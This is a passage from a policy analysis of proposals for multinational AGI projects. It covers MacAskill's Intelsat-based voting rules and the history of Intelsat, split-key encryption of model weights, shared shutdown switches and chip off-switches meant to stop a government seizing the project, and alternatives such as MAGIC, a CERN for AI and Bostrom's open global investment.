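- the limits on the model spec, for example a rule that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person;
- when to deploy a model or release its weights;
- whether to turn away an applicant or declare a country no longer in good standing;
- how to enforce the treaty, and whether to amend it.

The board would also need two thirds of the votes to adopt a responsible scaling policy, which sets the precautions a developer must take as its models become more capable.

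This list includes changes to the model spec, so a president who wanted a personally loyal AI would need foreign governments to agree. That is a stronger obstacle than anything in the plans for a purely American project. But the list omits training runs. Unless the scaling policy said otherwise, the United States could start one of any size by itself. It could apparently also allow an American company to train a model above 10^27 FLOP outside the project, as long as inspectors checked that the model was not learning to automate AI research.

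MacAskill does not define "deploy" either. If the word means only release to outsiders, the United States could use a new model to help build the next one without asking its allies. A few extra words in the treaty could add internal use to the list.

The draft treaty gives no role to any legislature. The American governor would presumably take instructions from the president, who would then control every ordinary decision. Congress could require the governor to seek its approval before voting, but only through American law.

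### Can the United States reach two thirds?

The United States could block any major decision, since everyone else combined would hold at most 48 points. Whether it could also pass one alone depends on how many of those points carry votes.

If countries buy all 23 points on sale and every point carries a vote, a two-thirds majority takes 66.7 points, so the United States needs 14.7 from others. The eight smaller founders have 15, which brings the nine founders to 67. Together they can outvote the rest of the world, whose 33 points fall just short of the third needed to block. But if another founder with more than a third of a point voted no, the United States would need support from non-founders.

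Points sold to companies stop carrying votes, which raises the United States' share of the vote. If companies bought all 23 points, only 77 points would still carry votes, and the United States would hold 67.5 percent of them, enough to meet the threshold alone. It would also meet the threshold if companies bought only 22.

The United States might be in the same position on the first day, before the project had sold anything. Under MacAskill's plan, the project would sell the 23 points gradually to pay for successive training runs. If the board counts only the points that someone owns, the United States would have the most power at the start, when the board would choose the developer and write the limits on the model spec.

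It is also unclear whether the 10 reserved points would carry votes. MacAskill ties votes to equity, but his draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and a country can be in good standing without being a member. If the reserved points carried no votes, the United States would hold two thirds of the votes once companies had bought 12 of the points on sale.

| Who votes | Points voting | Two thirds | US share | Extra points the US needs |
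|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with all 23 points sold to countries | 100 | 66.7 | 52% | 14.7 |
| The same, but the 10 reserved points do not vote | 90 | 60 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 51.3 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders only | 67 | 44.7 | 77.6% | None |

In the last two cases, only the founders' condition would require the United States to get anyone else's agreement. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so the United States would need five others, and any four founders could block it. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, four of them would together own only 7.5 points. The condition would also protect the smaller founders if a large country bought in. If China bought all 23 points, it and the United States would together have 75 and, without the condition, would not need anyone else's votes.

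But the founders' condition appears only in MacAskill's summary and explanation of the plan. His draft treaty requires only two thirds of the vote share. This is probably an oversight, since he presents the draft as a fuller version of the same proposal. If governments signed the draft as written and companies bought the shares on sale, the United States would not need any ally's vote to choose the developer, deploy a model, release its weights or amend the treaty, including the voting rules.

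Restoring the missing condition would solve most of this problem. The treaty could also require two thirds of all 100 points, whoever owned them, so the United States would always need 14.7 more points.

### How the United States lost control of Intelsat

The founders of the original Intelsat chose a voting formula that prevented the United States from passing decisions alone. The organization grew out of the US Communications Satellite Act of 1962. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain that the US government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that served mainly rich countries.

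The Act provided for a new private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), which started work on February 1, 1963, according to COMSAT (1978). Telephone and other communications companies chose six of COMSAT's 15 directors, public shareholders chose six, and the U.S. president appointed three.

The interim agreement that the United States and its allies signed in August 1964 divided votes according to expected telephone traffic, which favored the Americans. The treaty text (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966) lists the initial American share as 61 percent. Forethought gives it as 60.1 percent, but the members' shares add up to 100 only with the treaty's figure. Britain had 8.4 percent, and France and West Germany had 6.1 percent each. Countries that joined later could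 take no more than 17 percent in total, which kept the American share just above half.

Fourteen kinds of decision needed the votes of the United States, the largest member, plus at least 12.5 points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the United States also needed the support of at least one European member. If the committee had not agreed after 60 days, the requirement fell from 12.5 to 8.5 points for some decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. The United States could then go ahead with Canada, Australia and Japan, but not with Britain alone, which had 8.4 points.

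This formula would suit an AGI project better than a plain two-thirds rule. Because it counts points on top of the largest member's own, it works the same way however many shares lack votes. The 1964 list of decisions that needed allied votes was also more useful in that it included the budget and satellite launches, perhaps the nearest equivalent to training runs. MacAskill's list includes neither the budget nor training runs.

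COMSAT managed the satellite system as well as casting the American votes, which gave it a second source of power. It prepared the budgets and recommended which satellites to build, then voted on its own recommendations. The committee had some protection, since COMSAT needed its approval for any contract above $500,000 and had to give members the information they needed. In practice, the committee made most decisions unanimously. MacAskill's plan would separate management from voting by giving no vote to the company that developed the AI.

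American control declined after the members negotiated a permanent agreement, which took effect on February 12, 1973. According to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), no governor could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally. An important decision needed either four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all the governors except three, whatever their shares. The United States could block the first kind of majority alone, but needed three other governors to join it to block the second.

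The permanent agreement also created an assembly in which each country had one vote, although the board kept control of operations. COMSAT's management contract ended in 1979. In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat, and in 2001 the organization became a private company.

Intelsat shows that the United States will sometimes accept a weaker position in a strategic project it started. American negotiators expected their technological lead to shrink, so they gave up later influence in exchange for a quick agreement and control over the early decisions. The most important of these was the choice of satellite type, which determined whether the network could serve poor countries cheaply.

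### What happens when the treaty expires

MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary. Its members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

MacAskill suggests that a committee of experts settle any dispute over whether AGI has arrived, but he does not say who would appoint them. Under his voting rules, appointing them looks like an ordinary decision, so the United States could choose the experts and perhaps delay the deadline. The demanding definition of AGI would make delay easier, because a machine that could do every job would not count if it did some of them at a higher cost than a person.

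MacAskill's draft has no provision for what happens if members fail to agree by the deadline. The 1964 agreement set 1970 as the target for its replacement, but the members missed it by three years, and the old rules stayed in force in the meantime. The 1964 agreement also required the negotiators to make the permanent organization open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union and to give all its members a chance to contribute to general policy. MacAskill's draft has no comparable requirement.

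The United States would have half of the project's computing power on its territory if an AGI treaty lapsed, and would keep its majority of votes if the treaty continued by default. Either outcome would suit it fairly well, so it would have little reason to compromise. A better clause would cut the American share of votes to, say, 40 percent on the deadline unless the members agreed on something else.

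In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar defend a temporary treaty because nobody yet knows how to govern a world with AGI, and people will do better after more thought and with help from AI. This is a sensible reason to avoid permanent rules, but it depends on the allies still having bargaining power when the treaty ends. The European members of Intelsat expected to catch up with American satellite technology, whereas AGI could increase the leading country's advantage. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States might then be less willing to give up influence. In their scenario of very fast progress, five years could be far too long to wait.

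Voting rules would matter little if the United States could seize the project, so MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards, including split model weights and shutdown switches for all the founders.

### Would Washington join?

The United States already has the leading AI companies, so its reason for accepting even these limits is not obvious. MacAskill's main answer is that the country would give up very little and gain a monopoly it largely controlled.

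The plan would also share the cost. MacAskill estimates that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and he wants the project to fund runs several times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. For each trillion dollars, the eight smaller founders would together contribute $150 billion, in proportion to their equity, and buyers could provide another $230 billion. He does not say who would pay for the 10% stake given to countries in good standing.

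Allies could also offer skilled people and a secure supply of chips. Some foreign researchers might refuse to help build AGI for the United States alone, and some American researchers might distrust a purely national project. Countries in the chip supply chain could promise to serve the project first. The allies therefore have more to offer than they did in 1964, when the United States led in almost every part of satellite technology.

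The allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, supply China instead, close their markets to American AI or build a rival project, as European countries did when they founded Airbus to compete with Boeing. At the extreme, some countries might threaten cyberattacks or war. MacAskill recommends that the allies form a coalition before approaching Washington. European governments likewise negotiated over Intelsat as a bloc.

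He accepts that many of these threats seem unlikely today. He thinks they would become more credible if leaders expected AI to start improving itself very quickly, since every other country would then fear losing all its power. But he thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as important in the way electricity or the internet was. Even if they did expect rapid self-improvement, some would conclude they had no time to negotiate.

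The plan also excludes Taiwan, the most important chipmaking economy, from the founders because MacAskill wants China to be able to join. Taiwan could still buy shares under the name "Chinese Taipei". MacAskill's research with Hadshar describes the Taiwanese company TSMC as currently irreplaceable. Excluding Taiwan from the founders would weaken the allies' bargaining position, and China might still not join.

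Military use is perhaps the greatest obstacle. Armed forces built their own classified satellites, so Intelsat's members never had to share control over the most sensitive ones. Members of an AGI project would have agreed to stop training frontier models elsewhere, and the same model could write commercial software and plan cyberattacks. MacAskill and Hadshar think the problem is manageable if membership is small, or if only a few founders have full access to the technology. An American president would still have to ask foreign governments before deploying a system the Pentagon wanted, which would be hard to accept during a crisis.

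A smaller American share would give the allies more protection but make the United States less likely to sign. MacAskill mostly prioritizes getting the United States to sign. That is defensible if the alternative is an American project with no foreign votes, but less so if the alternative is well-regulated private companies, which he considers a serious option.

### Governing people who have no vote

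The nine founding countries have about 9 percent of the world's population. MacAskill calls the arrangement "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give countries other than the United States a real say. He and Hadshar argue that pushing for a global democracy might cause the United States to go ahead alone.

They also argue that representing everyone would improve the long-term future less than people might expect. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from several hundred million to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. In addition, most of the people affected by AGI would be future people, who cannot vote under either system.

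This is a reasonable argument about the variety of moral views represented, but it does not address whether the other 91 percent have consented. It also gives MacAskill little reason to prefer a multinational project to an American one, because the eight smaller founders would only slightly more than double the population represented by the United States. The better reason to include allies is that they could stop an American leader from becoming a dictator, and additional countries might be able to do that too.

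MacAskill and Hadshar reply that some additional countries might favor dictatorship. They cite a survey in 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents approved of rule by a strong leader or the military. In the countries most likely to join, the figure was 31 percent, which is much lower but still a worrying level of support in the countries that would be in charge.

MacAskill and Hadshar reject equal votes for every country because a citizen of a small country would then have much more influence than an American. If votes were based on current population, a country could use AGI to create millions of digital citizens and win control. Fixed shares avoid this, although MacAskill and Hadshar admit that the shares could become badly out of date.

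Countries without much influence would receive other benefits if they were in good standing. They could buy access to some of the project's models, trade in AI-made products and receive a share of the profits, and the members would promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Countries that lost good standing would lose these benefits and be shut out of AI-related trade. But the project itself would decide who was in good standing, and the draft names no court or outside body that could make it keep its promises.

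Developing countries have often resisted weighted voting. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough literature review, gives the example of the International Seabed Authority, which oversees deep-sea mining. Its members apparently would not accept weighted voting, and the United States stayed out. The review tentatively concludes that Western allies would accept weighted voting. This supports MacAskill's choice of founders but suggests that the project would struggle to attract many other members. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would instead spread influence more widely through open investment.

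MacAskill could add to his plan a modest form of representation that small countries had under Intelsat's permanent agreement. Any five or more members from the same region could together send a governor to Intelsat's board, however little they had invested, up to a limit of five such governors worldwide. In an AGI project, a governor from West Africa or Southeast Asia could hear about a planned deployment and object before it happened, even without enough votes to block it.

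## Controls that need several parties' consent: split model weights and shared shutdown switches

The votes in Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan would restrain the United States only as long as it obeyed them. A president who lost a vote could send soldiers to the data centers on American soil, which would hold half of the project's computing power, and carry on without the allies. MacAskill therefore proposes two technical safeguards against an American takeover. The first, if feasible, is to encrypt the model weights and give each of the nine founding members a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. The second is to give the leaders of all nine access to switches that shut down the data centers.

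MacAskill's draft treaty mentions neither safeguard. If governments signed it as written, the allies would have votes but no lock.

### Splitting a key among nine governments

Encryption scrambles the weights so that only someone with the key, a long secret number, can read them. The weights of a large model can fill terabytes, while a key has fewer than 80 digits, so the key is much easier to divide. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key, called threshold secret sharing. A chosen number of holders can reconstruct the key together, and any smaller group learns nothing about it.

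Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the system picks another number at random, here 3, and uses the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that numbers wrap around after 10, as hours do on a clock, so 13 becomes 2. Each holder receives one point on the line:

- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13, which becomes 2
- f(3) = 16, which becomes 5

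If the first two holders combine their shares, they can see that the line goes from 10 at x = 1 to 2 at x = 2. That is a fall of 8, which modulo 11 is the same as a rise of 3, so the key is f(0) = 10 − 3 = 7. The first holder alone knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. The key could be 0 if the slope were 10, 1 if the slope were 9, and so on through all eleven possible keys, all equally likely.

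Two points determine a line and six determine a fifth-degree curve, so the project would use a fifth-degree curve and a far larger modulus. Any six of the nine founders could then decrypt the weights, and any four could prevent it by refusing to take part, because only five would be left.

The six founders needed to decrypt the weights would not have to include the United States, although its equity would let it block any major decision in a vote. The United States would probably object to its allies being able to decrypt the weights without it. The project could require the consent of both the United States and five allies by encrypting the weights twice, giving one key to the United States and splitting the other so that any five of the remaining eight founders could reconstruct it.

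MacAskill's wording could also mean that the founders would hold pieces of the weights. At DeepMind, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) studied this approach in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, measuring how much training it took to restore a model's performance when some of its weights were missing. The difficulty depended more on which weights were missing than on how many, and they concluded that splitting might work where training is very expensive. A split key gives better protection because five shares of it reveal nothing. A government with most of a model's weights would have a head start on rebuilding the rest, and the United States would have the computers to do it.

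### Protecting a model that is running

Encryption works best for stored weights. Computers need decrypted weights to run a model, so the founders would have to decrypt them on the first day of use. MacAskill's example of an American takeover happens after the project has created AGI, when the model would probably already be running. In that case, the soldiers carrying out the takeover would not need anyone's share of the key. Encryption would still protect backups and any finished model that the founders had not yet agreed to use, provided nobody had copied the weights before they were encrypted.

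Confidential computing could narrow this gap. The hardware encrypts the data it holds in memory, using keys the machine's operator does not have. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a version that protects weights in memory and as they travel between linked chips. The hardware also produces signed evidence of the software it has loaded, so the founders could release their shares only to machines running software they had approved. That software could limit what the model was used for.

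However, Nvidia does not promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening a chip's package to probe its memory, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). A company that rents computers from a cloud provider can accept that risk, but a government that has seized a data center has the laboratories and time to attempt such an attack. The signed evidence also depends on the manufacturer's keys. Because Nvidia is an American company, a president might try to make it vouch for altered software.

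*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists two ways to avoid decryption. Homomorphic encryption computes directly on encrypted data, and secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result without showing one another their inputs. Both add so much computation that they have been impractical for frontier models.

Allies could also ask for their own copies of the model weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that a joint project with good enough security could transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each participating country. The United States could then no longer cut its allies off by seizing its own data centers. But each country could use the model without the others' consent, and spies would have more places to steal the weights from.

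### Who can switch it off?

MacAskill does not specify whether one leader could use the shutdown switch alone. If one leader could, a takeover would be hard to sustain, but even New Zealand could halt a trillion-dollar training run and demand concessions. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that parties who share control of a system might shut down their parts so often that the system becomes useless. If all nine leaders had to agree, no single ally could obstruct the work, but the United States could protect its own takeover by refusing.

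Any rule between these extremes reduces one danger by increasing the other. With nine founders, the number needed to approve a shutdown and the number needed to block one always add up to ten.

| Founders who must agree to shut down | Founders who can prevent it | Allies the US would need to keep running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |

The treaty could require fewer founders to agree to a short shutdown than to a long one, much as Hastings-Woodhouse would let one employee stop a training run but leave a restart to the board. For example, any founder could stop the computers for three days, after which work would resume unless four founders wanted a longer pause. A limit on how often each founder could do this would prevent one from stopping the project every week.

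A switch that sends an "off" signal fails if someone cuts the cable. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission. Each chip would contain thousands of small security circuits. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5 percent of an Nvidia H100. Each circuit has an allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when the circuit receives a valid signed license, and falls with every operation. When the allowance is zero, the circuit blocks something the chip needs, such as addition. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip.

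Petrie suggests that several independent parties jointly control the key that signs the chips' licenses, but leaves open who they should be. If they lost every copy of the key, the chips would never work again, and each backup copy would give thieves another target. Licenses might last for days so that a broken connection would not stop the work, but a government that seized a data center would then have those days to copy the weights onto ordinary chips. The United States has many ordinary chips, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so the off-switch would achieve little unless the weights were also secure.

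Who has to sign the licenses determines whom the system protects. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a license that is valid if any one of several major states signs it. Rivals could not disable a country's chips unless all of those states refused to sign. This arrangement would not prevent an American takeover, since the United States could sign its own licenses.

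In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes that industrial AI chips run only if three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all sign every week. Any one of the three could stop the chips by not signing, but each signature would cover every chip in the world, so no body could stop a rival's computers while leaving its allies' running. The same rule would discourage obstruction in a nine-member project, because a founder that withheld its signature would also stop the machines on its own territory.

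Aarne and Petrie offer a compromise for international rules that chips enforce. Every approving state must sign a new rule, which expires after, say, three months. If the states cannot agree on a replacement, a majority can extend the old rule, so no single state can extract concessions by refusing to sign. An AGI project could similarly require six founders to approve a new use of a model and five to renew an existing one. But if there are only three approving states, two of them can still threaten to let the rule expire unless the third gives them what they want. States might also agree to a stricter rule and then secretly extend the old one for their own data centers.

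### How ready is the technology?

Splitting a key is a mature technique. In 2010 ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, divided a backup key among seven people, five of whom must cooperate to recover it. The hardware for the other controls is much less advanced. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and gives the lowest rating to a requirement that several governments sign before a training run can start. The requirement resembles the nuclear two-person rule, but nobody has built a prototype or settled what happens if a signatory does not respond. MacAskill's plan gives allies no vote on training runs, which this control could have made up for.

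Off-switches inside chips get the second-lowest rating, "requires R&D". Researchers have suggested that several countries share the authority to disable chips, but Ansari found no detailed design. He cites an estimate that this kind of hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar estimate of two to five years for chips that run only the work an inspector has approved. An AGI project would need the chips only in its own data centers, so it might not have to wait for wide adoption. Even so, if development began in December 2026, the first chips would arrive between mid-2028 and the end of 2030.

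The main grants for this research in 2024 came to $4.1 million, less than 0.0005% of the cost of a trillion-dollar training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that most of the specific problems had received little or no work by early 2025, because they arise only when chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users all help a government deceive an inspector. An American takeover could come close to creating that situation.

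A project that started sooner could use simpler methods. Ansari rates on-site inspection as deployable now, and the founders could go further by posting staff from several countries at each data center, with access to the power supply. If soldiers arrived, the staff would cut the power, which would clear the readable weights from the chips' memory. If the project had stored only encrypted copies, the soldiers could restore power but could not restart the model without shares from five other governments. The staff might have only minutes to act, and the plan would fail if anyone had kept a readable copy.

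### Consent within one country

In a purely national project, everyone holding a share of the key would live under the government they were supposed to restrain. Senior officials would be the weakest choice, because the president could dismiss most of them and choose who inherited their shares.

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes that Congress ban the executive branch from using advanced AI for a list of easily abused purposes unless Congress has approved the particular system. The list might include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home. To seek approval, the president would send Congress the system's test results, its safeguards and a list of who could operate it. Congress would then negotiate changes and pass an ordinary law allowing only that system. O'Keefe compares this to the Senate's confirmation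 of senior officials. If one AI system can do the work of a whole department, its design matters at least as much as the choice of the department's head.

O'Keefe accepts the concern that Congress is gridlocked and knows little about AI, but thinks automating the government without closer oversight would be disastrous. O'Keefe also proposes a new congressional office of AI experts, with separate staff for each party. The plan would allow testing and development without approval, so it would not restrain an AGI project until the government wanted to use the model for something on the list. Officials and suppliers who willfully broke the ban would face criminal penalties, but the president could pardon them.

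A technical lock would be harder to ignore, though Congress itself probably could not hold a share of the key. Under *INS v. Chadha*, a committee that refused to release its share would be exercising an unlawful veto. A judge might be able to hold one, since judges already approve search warrants and secret surveillance, and the president cannot fire them. The judge could release the share each time the government justified a particular use of the model against people in the United States. Judges would be much less suited to deciding whether a training run was safe.

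Companies could also hold shares. If one company held part of the key and another ran the data centers, a president would need both to cooperate. But Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that a single company could end up controlling the whole system, and calls for guaranteed access to prevent this. It also urges writing a template for a coup-proof government project now, because governments will probably design such a project in a crisis and use whatever plan already exists. For autonomous weapons, it suggests requiring several people's authorization and limiting how much force one person can command. It notes that several military commanders refused orders during South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, which machines loyal to one leader might not do.

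A president could also use a national off-switch to punish companies that had displeased the White House. The Center for American Progress wants any executive power to restrict private models to come with mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override, though the president could veto the override. In a government project, the president might instead refuse to turn off a dangerous model, and a court could review that refusal only if someone had the right to sue.

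## Other multinational designs: an exclusive consortium, a CERN for AI, open investment and a treaty veto

MacAskill's plan would give the United States just over half of an AGI project, with voting rules, split keys and shutdown switches meant to restrain it. Other proposals would spread control through a single world laboratory, a European institution without the United States, or companies whose shares almost anyone can buy. A draft treaty from 2025 would stop the work and give the United States and China a veto each.

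### MAGIC: a monopoly without a board

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a laboratory that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. A treaty would create it and ban everyone else from training runs above a set size. They suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the size at which President Biden's 2023 order required companies to notify the government. Member governments would make cloud companies block larger runs and would check one another's enforcement. They would also track AI chips and restrict exports to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The consortium would lower the limit as algorithms improved.

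The laboratory would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, the best at the time, and try to make them provably safe before slowly building more capable ones. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would judge each proof. They also propose no governing board, voting rule or procedure for leaving the consortium.

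*Taking control* (2023) recommends the same consortium and promises "democratic oversight". Under its plan, innovation would go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had found it safe and beneficial. This would be hard to apply if those leaders disagreed. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could champion the project, and their presidents might well interpret the same test results differently.

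Any country could join and share the benefits, which would probably begin with scientific discoveries. But very few people would see the research. The laboratory would choose staff for their expertise, after security checks, and try to include people from many countries. Their work would be compartmentalized, and they would accept monitoring of their private lives and sign secrecy agreements that they could be imprisoned for breaking. The laboratory would vet its findings before sharing them, even with scientists from member countries.

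There is a good reason for this secrecy, since a technique that gets the same ability from a smaller, safer model might also make the largest models much more powerful. But a member government could end up paying for a laboratory it knew almost nothing about, and an employee who tried to warn that government might go to prison. The plan has no inspector and no protected way to report a danger.

The main restraint on the strongest member is the laboratory's location. Hausenloy and colleagues want it in a neutral country, such as Singapore, where an American president could not seize it as easily as a data center in Texas. The president could still withdraw the United States from the consortium and restart the work at home, where most of the leading companies already are.

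MacAskill writes in Forethought's plan that most of the gains from an international project would come from a monopoly on developing AGI and from limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. MAGIC provides the monopoly but almost none of the limits. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave political feasibility and legislation aside, which is reasonable in a short paper. But a monopoly makes it much more important to settle who is in charge, because no rival laboratory could catch its mistakes or compete with a leader who misused it.

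### CERN for AI: European governments on the board

CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for a similar institution for AI. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a design for one. The institution's goal would be "trustworthy general-purpose AI" rather than AGI, but it would train frontier models, and the design includes plans for models too dangerous to release. *CERN for AI*, an earlier report the think tank published under the name International Center for Future Generations, put the budget at €30–35 billion over three years.

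The founders would be countries in the European Union and the European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would get votes and access to an upper security tier, where in-house teams would do sensitive work. Partial members would pay less and have access only to a lower tier, which would cover less sensitive research and products that run in the cloud.

Each country would nominate a political representative to a Member Representative Board, and a supermajority would have to approve each nominee. This requirement could keep out unqualified appointees, but it could also keep out stubborn critics. The European Commission might have a seat to break ties.

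A country's voting power would depend partly on how much it invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Petropoulos and colleagues do not specify the weights, which could make a large difference to a country's share of the votes. In a group of 30 members where Germany provided 20 percent of the money, Germany would have 20 percent of the votes if they followed investment alone. It would have about 12 percent if half the votes were divided equally among members and half by investment. Germany could not pass or block a two-thirds decision alone in either case, whereas the United States could block one alone under MacAskill's plan. Strategic decisions, such as the policy on new members, could also need a supermajority of the founders.

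A program director would spend three months defending a research plan before a panel of experts, and the institution's managers would then decide whether to start it. The executive director could overrule and dismiss the other managers. Only "significant" decisions about scaling up or releasing models would go to the board, and the blueprint sets no computing threshold above which a training run counts as significant.

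Two expert boards would report to the governments' representatives. The Mission Alignment Board would audit strategic matters, publish parts of its findings and be protected from interference by management. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on larger models and check compliance with safety and security rules. Neither could stop a training run by itself, so they are closer to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board than to the board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes.

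The most useful idea in the blueprint is a plan for tightening the institution's own rules. The Mission Alignment Board would write down in advance which developments, such as a model with extreme military uses, should trigger new checks. Governments could then act quickly without inventing a procedure in a crisis. But one passage requires the executive director's approval of the plan as well as the board's, which would let the director veto limits on the director's own power, while another passage leaves the final decision to the board.

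The design gives parliaments no role. The managers would report to the board every quarter, and the board would operate "without formal external oversight". Petropoulos and colleagues argue that public bodies often examine small expenses closely while nobody answers for the big strategic choices. They want citizens to hold their own governments responsible for those choices. A national parliament could question its minister, but the minister could reply that the other countries had won the vote.

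The recommended legal form, a Joint Undertaking, would allow some outside scrutiny, since the European Court of Auditors already audits these bodies. The court reported that EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing undertaking, had only 36 staff, partly because it struggled to recruit specialists. However, auditors who can identify a staffing shortage would not necessarily be able to identify an unsafe model. EU governments must consult the European Parliament before creating a Joint Undertaking but do not need its consent, which helps explain how EuroHPC could begin work ten months after the Commission proposed it.

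Members could suspend a country's votes, cut its access to technology or expel it. The grounds would include leaking technology and "deliberate obstruction" of the mission. The obstruction ground is risky without a definition, because a country that kept voting against dangerous models could look obstructive to the other members.

By late 2026, the European Union appeared to have adopted only part of the idea. The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan announced the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which is meant to help scientists use AI and would include a European AI research council. The Centre for Future Generations' *RAISE the bar submission* says that RAISE could become the research hub of a CERN for AI "if designed properly". Supporters of the full project wanted much more. Pataki and Reddel, researchers at the same think tank, warn in *Why the Commission must think bigger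 on CERN for AI* that catching up will cost more the longer Europe waits. The Science|Business viewpoint article *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of a real pan-European research center.

The idea has also spread beyond the EU. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) urges "bridge powers", countries caught between the United States and China, to form a partnership, and cites CERN and Airbus as precedents.

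### Open Global Investment: shares instead of seats

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which one or more companies would build AGI, much as companies are trying to do now. People, pension funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them, and a host government, probably the American one, would set the safety rules. Bostrom offers the model for comparison with other plans and does not have "a very high level of conviction in it".

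The company would decide whether to train or sell a model, but the host government could forbid it or halt development until the company met the government's standards. Bostrom calls this a "dual veto" because a risky model would need the consent of both, whereas a Manhattan-style project would need only the government's. This is an advantage, at least while the company is able to refuse. But Bostrom also expects that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI improved very quickly. Officials might then work inside the company, and its leaders might meet regularly with a task force that could include the president and leaders of Congress. Working together more closely would make the company's consent a weaker independent check.

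Shareholders would have votes, but some shares might carry more votes than others. In Bostrom's example, three classes of shares carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Citizens of any country could buy the first class. The other two might be only for citizens of countries that accept common AI rules, and founders might get the 1,000-vote class.

Suppose a company has 900 shares with one vote each, 99 with ten and a single founder's share with 1,000. The founder would own 0.1 percent of the company and cast 35 percent of the votes. Bostrom suggests limiting each country's holding to perhaps 20 percent. If Chinese investors reached that limit with 200 one-vote shares, they would receive 20 percent of the profits and cast 7 percent of the votes. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, is troubled partly by the founders' power, and objected that the model would reward founders and early investors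 for work that had made the world less safe. Bostrom replied that governments could tax the largest fortunes more heavily, but should be reluctant to punish people who had followed the existing rules.

### The case against Manhattan, CERN and Intelsat

Bostrom's main argument against an American government project is that it would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people. He supports this by comparing it with open investment using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If Americans shared control of a national project equally and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's stocks. Open investment would therefore be very unequal, but slightly less so than nationalization.

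The comparison works better for money than for control. Special voting shares would make control more unequal than ownership, and most people who own stock through a fund do not vote those shares themselves. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. Bostrom compares fund managers to elected representatives, but unlike voting in an election, choosing a fund manager requires savings.

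A CERN-style project would include more countries, but Bostrom thinks it would be slow to set up, expensive for governments and hard to protect from spies, since its staff might come from all over the world. He considers Intelsat closer to his own model because its members invested money and expected a return. He thinks its weakness is that only governments could take part, whereas influential Americans who owned shares in an AGI company would have a personal reason to oppose a government takeover. He concedes that an official partnership might seem more legitimate and would probably share tax revenue more fairly, since the United States would collect most of the tax on an American company.

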